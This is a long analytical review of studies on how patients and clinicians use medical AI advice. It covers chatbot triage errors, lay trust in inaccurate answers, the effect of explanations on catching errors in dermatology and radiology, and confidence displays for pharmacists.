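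A patient has little to check a chatbot's answer against. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can look at the scan again, but someone who has never heard of a pulmonary embolism can't tell whether the chatbot was right to leave it out. The patient also decides alone. In a hospital, a nurse or a second doctor may catch the first doctor's mistake, but when a patient at home follows a chatbot's advice to rest, nobody else knows there was a decision to check.

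Most tests of medical chatbots skip the first of these steps. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own story and the tidy case in a typical test.

### The same chatbots with and without a user

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

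Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

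The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
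| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The first three rows show two drops. Out of 100 cases, the models alone would name a relevant condition in about 95. When participants described the cases to them, the models would name one in about 69, but fewer than 35 of the participants' final answers would include one. The second drop is larger, and it happened after a relevant condition was already on the participant's screen.

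This may be only partly underreliance, because the chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of those were relevant. A participant who picked a wrong condition from such a list followed one of the chatbot's suggestions and ignored a better one. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

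The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well participants chose a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models were also fairly weak at this task. A participant who followed the advice GPT-4o gave when it had the full scenario would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

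The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate somewhat under half. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag. Bean and colleagues don't establish why. The reason may be that a health service's web page on headaches, for example, lists the dangerous causes even if the reader doesn't think to ask about them.

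### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the chatbot asked or on their own, but the other nine apparently never did.

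Several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the chatbot towards a yes-or-no answer about stress. Two explained their decisions as if the chatbot were a person, and one of them gave as a reason that it "seemed pretty confident". A more sceptical participant held back some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. In the most alarming case, two participants described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

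Some lay participants were able to steer the conversation back on course after the chatbot made a mistake. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common any of these problems is.

### How far the result carries to today's chatbots

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and someone in real pain has more reason to keep asking questions. But they were also given a written list of every symptom and their medical history. A real patient has to notice the symptoms, remember when they started and realise which ones matter, so the experiment may have made this first step too easy.

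The larger doubt is whether these results apply to newer models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

Higher test scores can't show whether the gap has closed. When Bean and colleagues gave the three models licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how people would perform. An LLM playing the patient chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than the human participants. Its results were also far more uniform than theirs, and in 26 of the 30 pairings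 of a model with a scenario, its choice of action was always right or always wrong. Only repeating the experiment with current models and human participants would show whether people now do better.

A chatbot that asked good questions could close part of this gap, because the patient would no longer have to know what matters. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations in which the patient's information arrives a little at a time. At each turn, the model had to choose one of four actions, including asking for more information. When asking was the right action, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a short instruction prompting them to. Usually they recommended care before they had enough information. Another LLM classified the answers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that newer models still have the weakness seen in Bean's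 transcripts.

### Whether lay people can tell good answers from bad

Participants in Bean's experiment did little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions from a mixed list. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues tested the same ability more directly in a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*. They showed answers to health questions to 300 people without medical training. A doctor had written some of the answers for an online health platform, and an LLM had written the rest. Physicians had already classified the LLM's answers as accurate or inaccurate.

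Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from the doctor. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctor's. But they also rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctor's, and said they would be quite likely to follow them. Some of that inaccurate advice was potentially harmful, and some would have sent people for unnecessary care.

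People don't always follow advice they say they would follow, and the participants couldn't ask questions or look anything up. Doctors on such platforms may also write brief replies, so part of the preference could be for longer answers. Even so, the result is unsurprising, given that specialists sometimes accepted wrong output with the image in front of them. A patient usually has only the answer, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

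### How chatbots handle emergencies

A patient who wrongly thinks she has a cold will usually come to no harm. Deciding how urgently she needs care, which is called triage, matters more than getting the diagnosis right. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the person needs.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The company said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) counter that millions of people use such products to decide whether to seek care anyway. They tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. It had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency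 department now.

News reports said that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That is 33 of 64 responses, all from four cases. The cases covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), each described once with test results and once without. In a separate check with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses.

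In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. One version used the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and allowed no questions. Another presented the case in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. Two LLMs then sorted the free answers into the four categories, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

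| Responses that were less urgent than "emergency department now" | ChatGPT Health (of 16) | Six other models, choosing a letter (of 12) | Same six models, answering freely (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 6 or 9 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 | 0 | 4 or 5 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 | 8 | 12 |

The six models' under-triage rate was 17% when they answered the original prompt by choosing a letter, 21% when they had to choose a letter in answer to a patient's message, and 50% when they answered the patient's message freely. So any headline rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. The first column isn't quite comparable with the others because it includes all 16 versions of each case. On the plain version that the six models saw, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of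 the four cases.

The free answers were also less dangerous than "under-triaged" suggests. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scoring system had no category for such advice, so it often counted the answer as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report.

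Whether such an answer is safe depends on what the patient does next. A doctor would probably give the same answer over the phone but would stay on the line for the reading. The chatbot leaves the patient to take the measurement, understand it and act on it, and Bean's participants often went wrong at that point despite having the right answer. A test that scores only the chatbot's first message does not measure how well or badly the patient would have managed these steps.

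Changing the format can't resolve one disagreement. The man in the asthma case had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, which Ramaswamy's three physicians called an emergency. The physician who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, also a co-author of that paper, did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 failures, so the 52% figure depends heavily on who is right.

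ChatGPT Health's explanations are harder to excuse. In the asthma case with measurements, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then recommended waiting because the findings didn't prove that he was about to stop breathing properly. The mistake was the model's, because the user had supplied the crucial fact and the model had identified it as a warning sign.

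Later models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on patients' questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each model, GPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. This test also did not require anyone to describe their own symptoms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their own test was lenient because real patients leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can also answer questions, and that tests should let the chatbot ask them. Both points are fair, but Ramaswamy's seems stronger for now because the models in CARE-Bench usually failed to ask questions when they should have.

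### False alarms and missing warnings

ChatGPT Health also erred in the cautious direction. In cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home, it recommended a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 responses, though it never recommended the emergency department. Much of this came from missing information, as it recommended a visit in 95% of these responses when given only symptoms, but in 34% when also given test results and vital signs. For a young man with a sore throat and a negative strep test, it advised staying at home all 16 times. Without the test result, it advised him to see a doctor soon in 13 of 16 responses. Whether that counts as an error is debatable, because a careful doctor might well have wanted the test too.

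Including test results did not make ChatGPT Health better at recognizing how urgent emergencies were. It under-triaged emergencies in 56% of responses when test results were included and 47% when they weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. A patient who pastes in more results therefore won't necessarily get safer advice, particularly if some of those results are normal.

The oddest failure involved the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health is supposed to display when a user may be at risk of suicide. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his feelings, but in none of the 16 when his message also included normal blood test results. It appeared for only four of 14 versions of such cases, and was more reliable for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

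A user may be reassured when no banner appears, as readers seem to have been by unmarked mammograms. Unlike those readers, the user is the person at risk.

### Who acts on the advice without seeing a clinician

Most people who use chatbots for health also see doctors. In the survey by West Health and Gallup, 59% of recent users had researched with AI before a visit and 56% had done so after one. A clinician may be able to correct a chatbot's mistake if these patients mention what it advised.

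In the March KFF poll, 42% of people who asked AI about their mental health followed up with a provider, compared with 58% of those who asked about their physical health, according to Texas 2036, a policy organisation that analysed the poll. Similarly, in a later KFF poll covered by Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, 64% of people who got health information from social media said they often didn't follow up with a provider.

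Speed is the most common reason for asking a chatbot, but cost and access matter to a sizeable minority.

| Survey | Whom the percentages describe | Reasons connected with cost or access |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, March 2026 | People who used AI for health in the past year | Could not afford a provider, 19%; no regular provider, 18% (major reasons only) |
| West Health and Gallup, late 2025 | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Did not want to pay for a visit, 27%; no time to make an appointment, 21%; could not reach a provider, 16%; could not pay, 14% |
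| Pew, June 2026 | All US adults | Chatbots are free or cheap, 22% |

The Pew Research Center figure works out to about two thirds of the people who use chatbots for health, far more than in the other two surveys, but Pew asked a different question. Even someone with good insurance can like that a chatbot is free, while the 14% who couldn't pay for a visit are in a much more difficult position.

Young adults report the most trouble getting care. In the KFF poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for using AI for health advice was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 29% of the younger group and 12% of the older group.

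The published figures don't show whether people who can't afford a doctor are the ones who act on the chatbot's advice alone, though this is plausible. KFF did not ask people why they hadn't followed up, and some may not have needed to.

### Whether a chatbot is better than the alternative

Knowing that a doctor would do better than a chatbot doesn't help someone who can't get an appointment for six weeks. Their alternatives are a web search, a relative's opinion, social media or doing nothing, and a chatbot only has to be better than those. It is available at night, costs little, and can explain the same thing repeatedly. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists several uses that don't involve triage, including summarising test results and preparing questions for a visit. Refusing all AI advice would mean giving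 up these uses, a form of underreliance that harms people who have nobody else to ask.

Bean's experiment is the most direct test of part of this argument, because the control group used what people ordinarily have at home. People who used the chatbots chose no better course of action than the control group and were worse at naming the problem. But the control group could use a free, well-edited national health website in its own language, and the conditions were common ones. The argument is stronger for people who have no such source, or whose illness is too unusual for a general web page to cover. The experiment also shows room for improvement, since GPT-4o alone chose the right action about 20 percentage points more often than the people using it.

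Cautious advice has drawbacks too. If a chatbot sends someone with a harmless sore throat to a doctor, an insured patient loses an afternoon, but an uninsured one may spend a week's grocery money on the visit or decide to ignore the advice next time. Being told to "see a doctor within 48 hours" is also of little use to someone who turned to the chatbot because no doctor was available.

The access argument is weakest in an emergency. US law requires nearly all hospitals with an emergency department to examine and stabilise anyone who arrives, whether or not they can pay, although they may be billed later. Care is therefore available when false reassurance does the most damage. The argument is good for everyday questions, but how good depends on outcomes. A trial could offer a chatbot to some people who have no regular doctor, leave others with their usual sources, and compare delayed diagnoses,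 unnecessary visits and money spent between the two groups.

### What to include in a question

Since the most common fault in Bean's transcripts was a first message that left things out, a patient can improve the advice before the chatbot writes anything. A useful message covers:

- age, sex, long-term illnesses, regular medicines, and pregnancy if it is possible;
- each symptom, when it began, whether it came on suddenly, and whether it is getting worse;
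- anything that has changed recently, such as travel, an injury or a new medicine;
- what the patient has already tried, and whether it helped;
- any measurements, such as temperature, blood sugar or oxygen level, including the abnormal ones that seem unimportant.

An open question such as "What could cause this, and which of the causes are dangerous?" works better than a guess such as "Is this stress?" because it lets the chatbot bring up other causes. Patients can also ask what other information the chatbot needs, since it often won't request it unprompted. They can then ask how soon they should be seen and what change would make the problem an emergency. If the answer depends on a reading the patient can't take, the patient should follow the advice for the worse result.

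### Which answers to verify

AI advice that it is safe to wait most needs checking, because a missed emergency can be fatal, while a needless visit usually wastes time and money. The participants in Bean's experiment already leaned towards waiting too long. Patients can often check such advice the same day with a nurse advice line, a pharmacist or a national health service's page on the symptom.

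Patients should also verify anything they would act on exactly as written, such as a dose, advice to stop or combine medicines, or a phone number. A pharmacist or the leaflet in the packet is a better source on doses and medicines. When a chatbot lists several possible conditions, the patient should take the whole list to a clinician instead of choosing the one that sounds most familiar.

Asking a model the same question in different words can expose an unreliable answer, but matching answers can still be wrong. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, using settings that made its answers more repeatable. The model still rated urgent cases as less urgent than they were.

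AI explanations of a patient's existing diagnosis, or of the terms in a lab report, carry less risk because a clinician has usually seen the same result. They are still worth raising at the next appointment if they would change what the patient does.

### Which symptoms should not wait for a chatbot

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise people with worsening or worrying symptoms to seek medical care directly, though they do not think people should give up AI health tools. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists their examples of such symptoms: chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction, and a change in mental state such as new confusion.

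The cases that chatbots got wrong suggest some additions to the list. A sudden, extremely severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain; in one such case, a chatbot advised one of Bean's participants to lie down. Asthma that doesn't ease after repeated use of a rescue inhaler needs urgent care even if the person can still talk. Vomiting, great thirst or fast breathing in someone with type 1 diabetes also needs urgent care. Signs of a stroke, such as a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech, belong on the list even though ChatGPT Health handled stroke correctly, because typing a question delays treatment, which works best early.

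Anyone thinking of harming themselves should contact a crisis line (988 in the United States) or go to an emergency department, whether or not the chatbot displays a warning.

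## Whether explanations help users catch errors

If software tells a patient that her mole may be cancer because its edge is uneven, she can look at the edge and judge for herself. The main hope for explanations is that seeing the reasons for advice will help people spot the flaw when the advice is wrong. The worry is that plausible reasons persuade people whether or not the advice is right, since many harmless moles look uneven to someone who has just read that they should.

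An explanation that helps people catch errors should make them follow wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice. One that only persuades will make them follow advice more often whether it is right or wrong. Persuasion also raises average accuracy when the advice is usually right, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation helps people catch errors.

### What each form shows

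A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. It can expose a shortcut, for example if the colour lies on ink beside a mole. But it doesn't show how those parts affected the result, so a map centred on the mole could accompany either "melanoma" or "harmless".

Another form of explanation shows similar past cases from the software's training images. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used a version in which all the retrieved images had the same label as the AI's prediction. When the AI classified a mole as harmless, the user therefore saw three harmless moles and never a similar-looking melanoma.

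A written rationale gives reasons for a diagnosis in ordinary language, but they may not reflect how the model reached it. In Xu's experiments, one model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the image and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images, and prompted it to explain the diagnosis. Even when the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V wrote a rationale supporting it.

In a step-by-step explanation, an LLM works through the findings before giving its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman with a mass in one eye socket and tumours in her liver and spine. GPT-4's explanation listed the eye's years of blindness as a sign of long-standing eye disease and ended with the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. A doctor can check each of those steps, though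 they may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

Few experiments have compared these forms. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies that tested explanations from working AI systems on users, with an average of 34.5 users each. In 58 of them, the explanation showed which parts of the input mattered most, as a heat map does. Only four compared different methods of producing explanations, and only three tested people who had the relevant condition.

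### Lay people judging moles

Xu's study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is much larger than most of those. In the first of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training read a short guide to melanoma and then judged 12 photographs as melanoma or harmless mole. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of AI support: a prediction with only a confidence figure, or a prediction with a heat map, similar cases or a written rationale. The AI was wrong about two of each person's 12 photographs.

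AI support raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, so the AI mostly prevented false alarms and hardly helped people find cancers.

| Form of support | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
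| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every form of explanation increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, and the written rationale increased them most. This is the pattern to expect from persuasion, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the written rationale and the bare prediction could be due to chance, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Only the gap between those two cases was significantly wider with the written rationale.

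The quality of the rationale did not seem to matter much. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written rationales still raised accuracy about 11 points more than heat maps did. People apparently accepted the AI's conclusion without evaluating its reasoning.

GPT-4V's explanations more often cited ambiguous features than invented ones, which were rare. For one unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma, the explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person who checked this against the photograph could well have agreed, and would then have been more confident in a wrong answer.

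### Primary care doctors judging rashes

In Xu's second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the same four kinds of support. The AI was right on about 79% of the images.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any form of support. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says he thinks this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, so a bad explanation "gets caught".

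That conclusion goes further than the result allows. Without AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those images could fall by only 11 or 12 percentage points. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in accuracy. Lay people's accuracy could fall much further, because they were right about 70% of the time on their own. To show that doctors resisted bad advice, Xu and colleagues would need to measure how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but they report only the change in accuracy. The diagnosis a doctor already had in mind also seems unlikely to have been much protection, since it was wrong nearly nine times in ten.

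By the same figures, the doctors often seem to have relied too little on the AI. With AI support, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. A doctor who copied the AI's answer would have been right on about 79% of the images. Some caution was reasonable, since doctors seldom diagnose a rash from a photograph with no history. But a general reluctance to take the AI's advice would waste right advice as well as limit the harm from wrong advice, and this experiment can't distinguish such reluctance from skill at spotting errors.

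No form of explanation clearly improved on the bare prediction for doctors. The bare prediction raised first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points, heat maps by 21.6, similar cases by 21.0 and written rationales by 17.7, but the differences could be due to chance. However, doctors who read written rationales were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), which could help them decide when to refer a patient.

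The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence that knowledge matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that they deferred to incorrect advice noticeably more than the doctors did. But this comparison depends on a questionable measure of deference, which also affects the study's findings on the order of work.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

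In both experiments, about half of the participants recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's output first, then reconsidered each image with that output hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. Accuracy differed by half a percentage point for lay people and two points for doctors, and chance could easily explain both differences.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend human-first work, because more people in the AI-first groups were "deferential". The share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people, and 19 points higher among doctors who read written rationales. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

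The measure also works poorly for doctors. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI, is right on 11.5% of images, and sees two images that the AI gets wrong. The doctor has a 78% chance of getting both wrong (0.885 × 0.885) and so will usually count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right on 70% of images would have only a 9% chance of getting both wrong.

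This also weakens the study's finding that the most deferential people were the least accurate on their own. Less accurate people are more likely to fail on both images, whatever they think of the AI. The argument for human-first work needs support from other experiments.

### Radiologists and step-by-step accounts

In Spitzer's experiment, the longest reasoning helped most, which seems to be the opposite of what Xu's showed. The researchers randomly divided 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, answering in free text. One group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's advice as a standard answer, the third as a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, and the fourth as a step-by-step account.

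| Form of advice | How often the advice was right | Gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step account | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

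Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations followed wrong advice about as often as those who read a standard answer, so the explanations didn't seem to help them catch errors. They followed right advice more often, but mainly when the explanation contained mistakes (94% against 81%). If they had been checking the steps closely, those mistakes should have made them more hesitant. There were few such cases, so this is only a hint that they weren't checking closely.

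Much of the gain probably came from the advice itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Each case is worth five percentage points, so if every radiologist who saw the extra right answer got that case right because of it, it would explain 5 of the 7.2 points between the step-by-step and standard groups. Of the full 12.2-point gain, about 5 points would then come from having standard advice at all, up to 5 from better advice, and about 2 from the way GPT-4 presented it. Five points is a rough upper limit for the effect of better advice, and it assumes that the two formats differed on only one case.

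Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, they found that the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step format and 89.6% with the standard one, and they found no significant benefit. They fairly object that this leaves out the cases where AI made the most difference. The remaining cases were easy, and radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right. Each group had only 23 to 30 people, so the step-by-step group may also have had slightly better radiologists by chance.

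The result for lists is clearer, and surprising, because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases. In three of those, the right diagnosis was second on the list, but radiologists usually still chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. For the woman with the eye tumour, the list did not include melanoma. Lay users in Bean's experiment also chose badly from the conditions chatbots suggested, so medical training may not solve this problem.

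On these 20 cases, GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, including those who read its step-by-step explanations, so the radiologists would have done better by accepting all of its advice. They also rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so asking staff would have done little to help a hospital choose between them.

### Explanations that show their sources

An agentic system is an LLM that can use tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator. Some of these systems show the user what each tool returned. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the reasoning more convincing. For 315 cases, three physicians compared outputs from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o.

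In one case, a young woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways in people with asthma, and correctly switched to verapamil. A physician can verify the reason for the switch by looking up one fact.

The physicians preferred the agentic reasoning in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines (45% of those cases). But the system's final answers were right only 34.9% of the time, so physicians often preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Their preference for it over a worse alternative doesn't show that they were ready to act on it.

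Yan and colleagues also asked the physicians to rank the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The physicians ranked the agentic system's answer first in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 27.4% for o3 without tools. The paper calls this overreliance, but the physicians had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong. The ranking also exaggerates underreliance. When o3 without tools was correct, the physicians ranked its answer below first 52.9% of the time, which could mean that the agentic answer was also correct and better argued. Since nobody had to treat a patient or commit to a diagnosis, the study is better evidence about what physicians find convincing than about what they would do.

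Longer reasoning was not always more convincing. In the 50 cases where physicians rejected the agentic reasoning, the most common problem was repeated searches that took time to read and added nothing (21 cases). In another 15, the system had found relevant literature but misapplied it. A citation makes it easy to confirm that a source exists, but the physician still has to judge whether it applies to the patient.

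### What decides whether an explanation helps

A reader needs enough knowledge to see what an explanation leaves out. The lay person who confirmed that a mole was lopsided was right but, unlike a dermatologist, had no way of knowing how many harmless moles are lopsided. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar cases instead of written rationales, because comparing pictures takes more thought. In their own experiment, though, similar cases still misled lay people more than a bare prediction did when the AI was wrong. Showing the closest melanoma next to the closest harmless mole might work better, because it would supply some of the knowledge the user lacks.

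Checking an explanation also has to take less work than going through the case again. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, three times as long as its standard answers, and a radiologist with a long list of scans may read only the conclusion. An explanation is quicker to check if it rests on one or two facts that the doctor can look up or see on the scan, such as the asthma in the heart case. Doctors are more likely to check those facts if the explanation starts with them.

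The third factor is how often the advice is right. Lay people in Xu's experiment did best overall with written rationales because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Their gains and losses can be combined for an AI of any accuracy:

*average change = (share right × gain when right) − (share wrong × loss when wrong)*

With an AI that is right 83% of the time, this gives a gain of about 7.7 points for the written rationale and 4.7 for the bare prediction, close to the measured results. With an AI that is right half the time, both reduce accuracy, the written rationale by 3.9 points and the bare prediction by 3.0. The written rationale overtakes the bare prediction when the AI is right about 58% of the time, but it doesn't improve accuracy until about 61%, and the bare prediction doesn't until about 63%. People would probably become more sceptical of an AI that was often wrong,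 so the exact figures are uncertain.

Judged by average accuracy, persuasive explanations look better as models improve, and current models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments. But average accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm over a harmless mole. A clinic that wants explanations to help people catch errors should therefore measure how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, with and without the explanation.

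## Confidence displays, order of work and required checks

Users may not check an explanation even when the software gives one. Developers have also tried changing how the software presents its advice. It can display a confidence estimate, withhold its answer until the user has entered their own, or require an extra step before the user can accept the answer.

### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence figure should help users decide which advice to doubt. A radiologist might accept a finding marked 95% and take a second look at one marked 60%. This works only if the figure is lower on the cases the tool gets wrong, which good calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

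The figure also has to match the tool's accuracy on its current patients. Suppose an image-reading tool shows 90% confidence in its answers. At the hospital where its developers tested it, 90 of every 100 such answers are right. At a hospital with a newer scanner, only 70 per 100 are right, but the screen still shows 90%. A radiologist who sees that figure has a reason not to check the scans herself, and if she accepts 100 of these answers, she accepts 30 errors instead of 10.

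Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested a confidence display on a routine task, comparing the pills in a filled bottle with a reference picture. Thirty US pharmacists each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. For 15 of them, the AI showed only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 predictions, which the software made by running the same photograph through its network repeatedly, with different connections randomly switched off each time. Predictions bunched at a high probability indicated high confidence, and scattered ones indicated uncertainty. Bunched predictions can still be wrong, for instance when the pill was not in the network's training data.

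The researchers deliberately included many mistakes by the AI, so 18 of its 100 recommendations were wrong. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
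| Right pills, AI says reject (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept the wrong pills. They base this on two bottles, for which pharmacists made 25 right decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 out of 30 without it. Across all 1,500 decisions in each group, pharmacists with the histogram caught about 16 more wrong bottles but rejected about 34 more right ones.

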